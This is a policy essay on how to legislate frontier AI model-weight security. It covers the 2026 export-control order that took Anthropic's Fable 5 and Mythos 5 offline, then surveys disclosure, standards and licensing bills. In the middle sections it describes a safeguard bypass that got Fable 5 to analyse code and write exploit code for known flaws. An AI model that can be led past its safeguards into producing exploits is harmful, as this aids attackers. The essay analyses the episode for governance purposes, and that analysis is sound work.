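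A laboratory that orders anthrax knows what it is getting, but AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, as Belfield concedes. Regulating dangerous models by naming them on a list would therefore be far too slow. The Select Agent Program, which relies on such a list, didn't add the SARS virus until 2012, nine years after the outbreak ended. The rule on risky experiments is a better precedent, since it applies before anyone knows the result. A law could likewise require strong protection for any training run that might produce a dangerous model, and let the lab relax that protection if tests show that the model is weaker than expected.

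Biology also has useful work that depends on dangerous materials, such as vaccine research with live viruses. A hospital laboratory may find plague in a patient's blood without being registered to keep it, and the rules exempt the laboratory if it reports the finding and promptly transfers or destroys the sample. But the programme oversees only a few hundred registered organisations, whereas a popular AI model has millions of users. The FBI could check everyone who is able to copy the weights but not everyone who asks the model a question, so rules of this kind should apply to holding the weights and leave ordinary use to other laws.

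AI has no agreed unit equivalent to the gram of plutonium. Two small stocks of plutonium add up to a larger one, but two models that each fail to break into a network don't necessarily succeed together. Training compute can be measured, but a given amount produces more capable models each year, while a gram of plutonium is as dangerous as it was in 1945. The nearest substitute is a model's result on a hacking test.

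Belfield answers these difficulties by arguing that frontier AI depends on things a government can see. A regulator can inspect the few large sites where companies train the strongest models, even though it can't watch every hard disk. Belfield acknowledged in 2024 that the argument would weaken if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. Algorithms have since improved greatly, but frontier research still takes enormous computing resources, so the companies remain few and easy to find.

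Guarding a few sites seems feasible for models that a lab uses only internally. It is harder for a model sold to the public, because the lab runs copies in many data centres. A concentrated supply chain doesn't stop smuggling either. Chips are much harder to hide than a model file, yet Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months.

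The design basis threat is probably the most useful idea to borrow, because it specifies the attacks a lab must prepare for without requiring a unit for measuring danger. But the nuclear rules excuse reactor operators from defending against enemy states, and an AI law that copied this exemption would miss the most serious threat to model weights. A law without the exemption would require more of a software company than the NRC requires of a reactor operator. A fair compromise would make the lab responsible for stopping attackers up to a stated level of capability, and require the government to help defend against stronger ones by sharing intelligence and assisting with staff vetting.

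### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When the US government applied a weapons-control law to an AI model, it used export control, which restricts sales of civilian technology with military uses. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order of 12 June 2026 as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

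Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If an engineer in Ohio shows a controlled design to a French colleague, that counts as an export to France. The rule doesn't apply to permanent residents.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the president's executive order had set up a voluntary review for such models. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of the safeguards that distinguish the public Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, about it (Rasser 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). A day of tense calls followed, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,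 failed to change officials' minds, according to a Politico account cited in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on Friday afternoon, in a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including those it employed. In the letter, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports.

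Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. An internet address indicates a user's rough location but not their citizenship. Business customers' software might also send requests to Fable 5 automatically on behalf of foreign staff whom Anthropic had never dealt with. According to Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, this was apparently the first time the US government had forced a commercial AI product offline.

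Lutnick restored access to the models in stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, and let foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic use it. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day, nearly three weeks after the shutdown.

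In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of "Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to a statement by Lutnick quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. The dispute was about one bypass, but the commitments that ended it also covered models that didn't yet exist.

### How dangerous the bypass was

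Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that no company could prevent every bypass, so applying the directive's standard to every company would essentially stop all new frontier models.

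The government described a much more serious flaw. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, wrote that the bypass gave users "the operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Sacks said officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, officials had issued the order "reluctantly" and would lift it once Anthropic patched the flaw.

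The best argument for moving quickly is that the public version contains the same abilities as the restricted one. If a bypass had unlocked all of them, the company could not have undone whatever attackers did before it noticed, and a regulator who waited for proof of harm would have acted too late.

Later tests supported Anthropic's case. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration. If weaker models on public sale could write this code, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to limit what an attacker could do.

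More than 80 security professionals agreed and signed an open letter against the order, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. As Fortune's *Fix this code* (2026) reports, they wrote that AI had been finding bugs and producing working exploits at a superhuman level since the previous year. Not all of this support was independent, since Anthropic had engaged Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who criticised the order, to review Amazon's findings.

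Anthropic fixed the bypass anyway, with a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often. This somewhat supports the government's position that Anthropic could fix the flaw, but it doesn't show that the flaw justified a worldwide shutdown.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company, in writing and without public notice, that it needs a licence. The government had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the rule cited in the letter an odd choice. That rule concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality, so a Canadian hospital needed a licence just as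 a Russian spy agency did.

The deemed-export theory works only if the company releases technology. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest example, but customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees. Some of a model's answers might also count as technology if they contained information needed to build or use controlled hacking tools. The letter, however, named the models and did not single out any kind of answer.

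Treating every use of a model as an export is harder to justify. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the export rules, has long treated cloud computing as a service the rules don't cover. It also said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. Commerce could reply that customers can copy some of a model's ability by distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

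No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company that had lost access, asked a federal judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

Export law no longer has a listed control written specifically for model weights. The Biden administration created the only one in January 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it, and BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the new rule instead restricts exports of advanced chips to data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing to Chinese companies.

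Even that step may exceed BIS's powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it thought it needed the legislation. The bill has not become law.

Export controls also do little to secure a lab. The June order did not require Anthropic to store its weights more safely, keep fewer copies or watch its network more closely. It could have kept weights from foreign employees, but American employees can steal them too.

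### Notice, evidence, foreign staff and appeal

The order took effect as soon as it arrived, three days after the models went on sale. It was also secret, so customers could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June. A written warning that described the flaw and set a deadline would have given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. It would also have left a record of what officials asked for and what Amodei refused, which is unclear from the two sides' public accounts.

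Urgent cases may allow only hours of warning, but the order can still be narrow. Rasser proposes a patch and monitoring for a narrow bypass, tighter access for a moderate risk, and an emergency order only for an acute threat. Under this scale, Commerce could have told Anthropic to block one technique while everyone else kept using the model. The broader order hurt defenders, and Axios reported that it weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities.

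The evidence came from Amazon's report about Anthropic. Amazon sells its own AI models, but it also had a large investment to lose if Anthropic suffered. A neutral assessment was even more important because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after a dispute over military use of its models. Rasser argues that even a sound technical case needs an independent check, without claiming that the order was retaliation.

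Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member pressed him on whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing body. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a weakness, so the two accounts don't strictly conflict, but the government has not published the assessment that would show whether this one mattered.

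The most useful test would have been to give the same code to older models and compare the results, which anyone with the Amazon report could have done easily. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick whether other public models had the same ability and whether his department had judged them all by the same standard. A statute could require the comparison with older models before any order that withdraws a model.

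Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale for judging a bypass. It would score how much ability the bypass adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort it takes and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. It could score high on the last two, since it needed only a simple request and soon became famous. Adding the scores together might make a harmless bypass look serious. The ability gained should come first, because a bypass that makes it easy to get what older models already provide is no great threat.

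The restrictions on foreign staff were self-defeating. Rozenshtein warned that they could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again but left the restrictions on Fable 5, the version whose safeguards needed work, in place.

A longer ban would have made it very hard for American labs to recruit abroad. The Select Agent Program's approach is better because it checks each person and excludes only a few nationalities outright. Citizenship is a poor predictor of who will steal. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from an American scientist at an Army laboratory who had permission to work with the bacterium.

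Applications for export licences normally go to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy for review, but Kessler said that "is informed" letters don't need the same process. Anthropic also had few ways to contest the order. The export regulations allow an appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, but Lutnick, who signed the letter, outranks that official. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the statute under which companies usually challenge federal agencies in court. A challenger must therefore argue that the government had no legal power to act at all, which is harder than showing that it got the facts wrong.

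Nuclear law lets a regulator act immediately while giving the licensee a way to challenge the decision. Under 10 CFR 2.202, the NRC can issue an order that takes effect at once, but the order has to state the facts behind it. The licensee can demand a hearing and can also ask to have the immediate effect set aside because the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". An AI security law could copy this procedure almost word for word.

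Rasser would add time limits. An agency would check an urgent claim within 72 hours, order a temporary remedy if the check supported the claim, and publish a written decision within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline, and a court could review it. Three days is far too short to test a new model fully, but it should be enough to check one alleged bypass if the agency tested the model before release. Rasser suggests building the agency around CAISI, which had roughly 30 staff in July.

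## Choosing between disclosure, standards and licences

The Commerce Department had to stretch export law in June because Congress had never decided how far the government may direct a frontier lab. A government can rely on companies' promises, require each company to publish a security plan and follow it, set minimum standards itself, or forbid a company to release or use a model until an official approves it. Most of the bills in Congress combine several of these approaches.

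An imaginary lab has a new model that reliably writes working exploits, and it lets 400 researchers copy the weights to their laptops. This falls short of even RAND's second security level. Whether the lab is breaking the law depends on whether the legislature chose disclosure, standards or licences.

### Promises

AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a voluntary accord with him in September. He called the agreement "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

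His executive order of 2 June takes the same approach by providing for 30 days of early government access to covered frontier models. Politico reported that an earlier draft proposed up to 90 days, which some industry officials called too onerous. The access gives agencies time to learn what a model could do to banks or military networks, but companies can legally decline. The imaginary lab could refuse to take part, or it could hand over the model and leave the laptops as they are.

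A lab that breaks a security promise runs some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission treats false security claims as deception of customers, and it sued the hotel group Wyndham over such a claim in 2012. That theory applies more easily to hotel guests whose card numbers leak than to strangers harmed by a stolen model. A lab can also protect itself by promising very little.

Supporters of self-policing can point out that labs know their own systems and can change a control overnight, while an agency needs months to change a rule. OpenAI tightened its security in August as soon as it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, though no statute required it to. AP reports that Trump also sees the industry as vital to global competition. If rules slowed American labs enough for a Chinese lab to overtake them, the most dangerous model would belong to a company not bound by American law.

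The argument that regulation would erode America's lead over China is much weaker for security rules than for other kinds. If a Chinese intelligence service steals a lab's weights, the lab loses the lead that the absence of rules was supposed to protect. Competition also discourages each company from spending on security if its rivals don't. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, told a technology summit in October that there was "too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary safeguards to last.

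### Plans that a company must publish and follow

California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Among other things, the framework must describe the developer's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's list closely and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 also requires an outside audit.

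CSIS sees signs of a consensus around published frameworks. Legislators reached it partly because stronger bills failed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047. New York's legislature passed a version of RAISE in 2025 that would have barred the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban.

These laws require a lab to follow its own framework, but the lab decides what the framework promises. If the imaginary lab's framework promises "access controls appropriate to each role", the 400 laptops may well comply. If it promises that weights stay on servers, the lab is breaking the law, but it can rewrite the framework. SB 53 allows a developer to make a material change as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Had SB 53 been in force when Anthropic narrowed its security standard in 2025,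 it would have required little more than an explanation.

Anthropic argued for a disclosure law in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, because safety and security practices were still at an early stage and a detailed rule might have locked in a poor method. The company also wanted the law to forbid labs from lying about whether they follow their frameworks, so that existing whistleblower protections would apply. If a lab's published framework is specific, an engineer who finds model weights on a laptop can check it and report a specific violation. Published frameworks also let legislators see which measures several labs have managed to adopt, before they make any of them compulsory.

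Disclosure works less well for security than for most other risks. Outsiders can judge a biology test from a good description of it, but a description of a lab's defences detailed enough to judge them would also help a thief. SB 53 therefore lets a developer redact what it must to protect its cybersecurity, provided it keeps the full version for five years. The July U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would also send the full version to an Under Secretary of Commerce, so at least one official could read the redacted parts.

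The size of the fine matters too. A measure that costs $200 million is not worth taking just to avoid SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has the same maximum but counts each day as a separate violation, so a violation that lasted a year could cost a lab $365 million. That is enough to make the measure worth taking, but only for a lab that had promised to take it.

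Disclosure rules can also conflict with free-speech law, because they compel a company to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A court would probably be more willing to uphold a duty to publish a list of who can copy a file, because such a list is more clearly factual.

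### Standards that the government sets

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that no law or proposal at the time required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. A company can write a weak safety plan, follow it and still comply with the law.

That is a fair criticism of the state laws but not of the EU AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and provide an adequate level of cybersecurity. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

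The imaginary lab would have great trouble persuading the Commission that its security was adequate with 400 copies of the model on laptops, whatever its own plan promised. A lab with better security faces more uncertainty, since nobody knows whether SL3 is adequate for a model that foreign spies want. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes the Commission's guidelines and Code of Practice as the most authoritative reading short of a court ruling, but neither binds a court.

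The July text of the FRONTIER Act is closer to a binding standard than it first appears. It requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, "Cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". It also directs the Under Secretary to issue "minimum requirements" for frameworks within 180 days, and these must address every topic a framework must cover. The bill's term "nonpublic" is clearer than California's "unreleased", because a model sold through a website has in one sense been released even though its weights are secret.

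An ambitious Under Secretary could read that as a power to demand central storage and two-person approval. A developer would reply that the Under Secretary may decide only what a framework must describe. This is the most important ambiguity in the bill for weight security, and Congress could resolve it in one sentence.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed assessor to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. If the assessor finds the imaginary lab's security far too weak, the lab has 14 days from receiving the report to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, and the assessor then gives an opinion on the response. The bill fines developers that skip these steps or misrepresent the facts, but it has no fine for inadequate security itself. Another clause requires the Under Secretary to write rules on circumstances "mandating corrective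 action", which might fill the gap, but that clause appears among the rules for licensing assessors.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the November revision of the FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. They consider the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, the strongest of the three main bills. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external use, and would require models to meet government standards. "No industry gets to police itself," Jacobs said in the announcement (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Standards for how a model behaves don't secure the building that holds its weights, so the final bill should mention weights expressly.

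Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification, and thinks fixed standards are a mistake. Capitol Releases quotes him as saying that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", because the technology moves faster than any law. He would rather have a competitive market of verifiers who answer for real-world results. A statute that specifies the attacker labs must defend against, and leaves the list of controls to a regulator, avoids most of the problem with fixed standards.

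A slow start is harder to avoid. According to Hashim and colleagues, most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, task length would grow about fourteenfold in 18 months. Most of the July FRONTIER Act would start sooner. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, companies would have until 1 March 2028 to publish their frameworks. But the largest developers would not need to hire a licensed assessor until late November 2028 if the licensing rules took the full 180 days and the first assessor got a licence three months later.

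From its first day, the law could forbid a lab to weaken its existing security commitments without the regulator's consent. The leading labs have already published such commitments, so they would need no time to prepare. But the rule would be strictest for the labs that promised most, and a lab that expected the law might weaken its commitments before it took effect.

Agency capacity is also a limit. Discussing OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a pre-release check would constrain labs only as far as CAISI has the capacity to carry it out. CAISI had roughly 30 staff in July, enough for six people at each of about five frontier labs if they did nothing else. The paper also notes that with so few labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new industry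 of private assessors. Capacity is less of an obstacle for weight security than for model safety, because plenty of people already know how to inspect access lists, locked rooms and network logs, whereas very few can judge whether a new model will misbehave.

Critics of regulation also worry about capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator. Techdirt complains that a handful of giant companies could lock in a "regulatory moat" against competitors. Applying the rules only to the largest developers reduces that danger, but those developers could still steer the regulator towards standards they already meet. A binding SL3 standard, for example, would look like an achievement but change almost nothing if every leading lab had already reached SL3.

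### Approval before release

On 3 December 2026 Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require companies to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Private assessors would examine the models. Schiff had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that the law should require truly independent monitors at every company.

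A licence puts the burden of proof on the company, which must show that its security is adequate before it can begin the licensed activity. This gives it a strong incentive to produce the evidence quickly. Under a disclosure law or a standard, an agency has to find the problem and prove it, perhaps after the damage is done, which matters when the harm can't be reversed.

Supporters of licensing gained another argument in June. ARI describes the restrictions on Anthropic's models and a request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 as "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* reports that the letter restricting Anthropic's models gave the company roughly 90 minutes to comply. Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* argues that licensing by export control is worse than a dedicated agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration,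 which approves medicines. If the government is going to decide which models people may use, a statute with published criteria and deadlines would restrain officials more than the present arrangement. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's approach.

Opponents reply that requiring approval would slow releases, keep out new companies and move power from innovators to regulators. A statement quoted in thezvi's *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* makes these objections and warns that such power is "ripe for abuse no matter the administration". EFF, the digital rights group, argues that the Pentagon's earlier sanctions against Anthropic were retaliation for the company's refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. Licensing would make retaliation easier, because an official could block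 a product by not answering the application, whereas a ban requires a pretext. A deadline for the agency's decision would help only if missing it had a consequence. Automatic approval would protect the company, but it could let a dangerous model through because the agency was short of staff.

Some lawyers would also challenge a licence as a prior restraint, meaning a government order that stops speech before anyone hears it. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called an earlier AI licensing proposal "abjectly unconstitutional" on this ground, in a comment reproduced in thezvi's *RTFB*. The policy writer Dean Ball takes the risk seriously but doesn't think it rules out regulation. He says the risk is partly why he has always focused on regulating the labs as entities instead of their models, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*. A duty to secure model weights is even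 easier to defend, since most frontier companies want to keep their weights secret anyway.

Approval under the MONITOR Act comes too late for security. The imaginary lab could train its model, use it internally for months and leave copies on 400 laptops, and would need permission only to sell access. By then a spy might have had the weights for half a year. The SAFE AI Act would require testing earlier, before internal use, but the weights would already exist.

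A licence to hold dangerous weights would fit the problem better, much as a laboratory must register before it can keep anthrax. The July FRONTIER Act includes a registration requirement that could become such a licence. Starting a year after the Act became law, no large developer could "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a statement with the Under Secretary and paying a fee. The statement covers the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, but not its security. If Congress also required an inspector to confirm that the lab met the security standard, registration would become a security licence that applied before the model was finished.

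### Who could stop a model, and on what evidence

The three main bills would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

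| Proposal | Main duty on the lab | Who could stop a model | State laws on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Follow a published plan; the largest labs also hire an assessor | Commerce Secretary | Largely overridden |
| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | Independent assessment, with no binding federal safety standards | Commerce Department | Stronger laws survive |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Independent evaluation | A federal court, if Commerce asks | Largely overridden |
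| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Get approval before release | Commerce Department | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Meet government standards, which evaluators inside the lab check | Commerce Secretary | Stronger laws survive |

The July FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for an emergency. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which must be a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An order could apply to only some users or purposes, and it could depend on whether the lab has installed particular security measures. The Secretary could therefore forbid the imaginary lab to use its model until the copies on the laptops were gone.

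The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. It could ask for a hearing within 10 days, see the information behind the order and get a decision within 30 days of asking. The government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only on fresh findings. Anyone who broke an order could be fined $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

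This would have given Anthropic much of what it lacked in June, namely reasons, evidence and a hearing. But apart from constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, so no court would ever review an order that lapsed. The shutdown of Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks, so the Secretary could have imposed the same shutdown under this bill and let the order expire before a judge saw it. The bill does forbid a second provisional order on the same facts.

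The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The limit might not apply to an official who gave some other reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign army, which was the subject of the rule cited in the letter to Anthropic.

The emergency power has a more serious gap as a way to protect weights. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a model's "storage", but the power to issue orders covers only development, deployment and internal use. If a lab stopped using a dangerous model and left its weights on a badly guarded server, the Secretary would have no clear authority to make the lab move them. Adding "storage" to the emergency power would fix this. Proving imminence would still be difficult, because poor security creates a serious, constant danger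 that rarely looks imminent on any particular day.

Anthropic's draft would make blocking a model considerably harder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Commerce would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of roughly the same size from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Hashim explains that Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft doesn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

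Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved after losing two products on a Friday afternoon. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concludes that Anthropic fears having rules enforced against itself more than it fears that the government can't enforce them against everyone. A better compromise would let Commerce act first but require a court to review the order within days, whether or not a final order followed. Under that rule, Anthropic would have lost the products for a weekend in June instead of nearly three weeks, if the court had found the evidence as weak as later tests suggest.

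The draft would let evaluators certify themselves and would never let the Commerce Department set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. The draft may be better on security than its reputation suggests, though. Hashim says it has good provisions on companies' security protocols, and the June framework behind it called for "a robust security program", as Quartz (2026) reported. A legislator could adopt those provisions without the rest of the draft.

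After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs promised to revise the language on state laws. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a tougher law that Amodei outlined on 30 November. It would require risk assessments before training, evaluators with "employee-like access" and safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models. The assessment before training is the most useful part for security because it happens before there is a model to steal.

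### Whether states may go further

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law on the same subject. The first version of the FRONTIER Act was part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June. The draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought preemption made it worse than nothing.

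Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for the whole country. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor, contrasted the FRONTIER Act with a "fifty-state patchwork" in the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The concern is partly valid for security rules, because a lab usually guards a model with one network and one set of staff. If New York required the lab to keep detailed records of every login and Illinois required it to delete them, the lab could not obey both. But the existing state laws are very similar, so the patchwork is mostly hypothetical for now.

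The July bill covered fewer subjects but dropped the three-year limit. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting. Trahan's office had said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be federalised, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

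Security standards are not one of the three areas, so the July bill, read literally, would let California order every lab to keep its weights on central servers. But California could not require labs to disclose how they did so or to let outsiders assess whether they had. With almost no way to check compliance, a state attorney general would find such a standard very hard to enforce, whether Congress intended this or overlooked it.

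By December, none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that Anthropic had taken a similar position in June, when it opposed preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the company's own framework. Anthropic's October draft was hard to reconcile with that position.

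California may act first. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released in November would have the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations are not law, but Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through. Wiblin thinks a court challenge is now a bigger threat to the plan than Congress.

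If California set the strictest standard for protecting model weights, it would in practice decide how every large lab in the country guards them, because a lab is unlikely to build a second, weaker system for the same model in another state. Critics could fairly object that only Californians elect the legislators who would write the rule. Their case for preemption would be stronger if Congress had a binding standard to replace it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain, and Trump could veto a bill that the new Democratic majorities pass.

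## Who may use a restricted model, and what happens to the flaws it finds

None of these bills is law yet, so frontier companies still largely decide who may use their best hacking models. Anthropic and OpenAI have used staged access, giving a model to vetted defenders first so that they can find and patch flaws in important software before attackers have anything comparable. Staged access protects the public only if the patches reach people's machines in time.

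### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release and began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model. The eleven outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

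At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. A bank that found a flaw in a component used by hospitals might have been unable to warn those hospitals. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed the terms in May to let partners share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers or the public if they followed responsible-disclosure rules. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* notes that members of Congress had worried that secrecy would hinder other defenders.

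By 22 May about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

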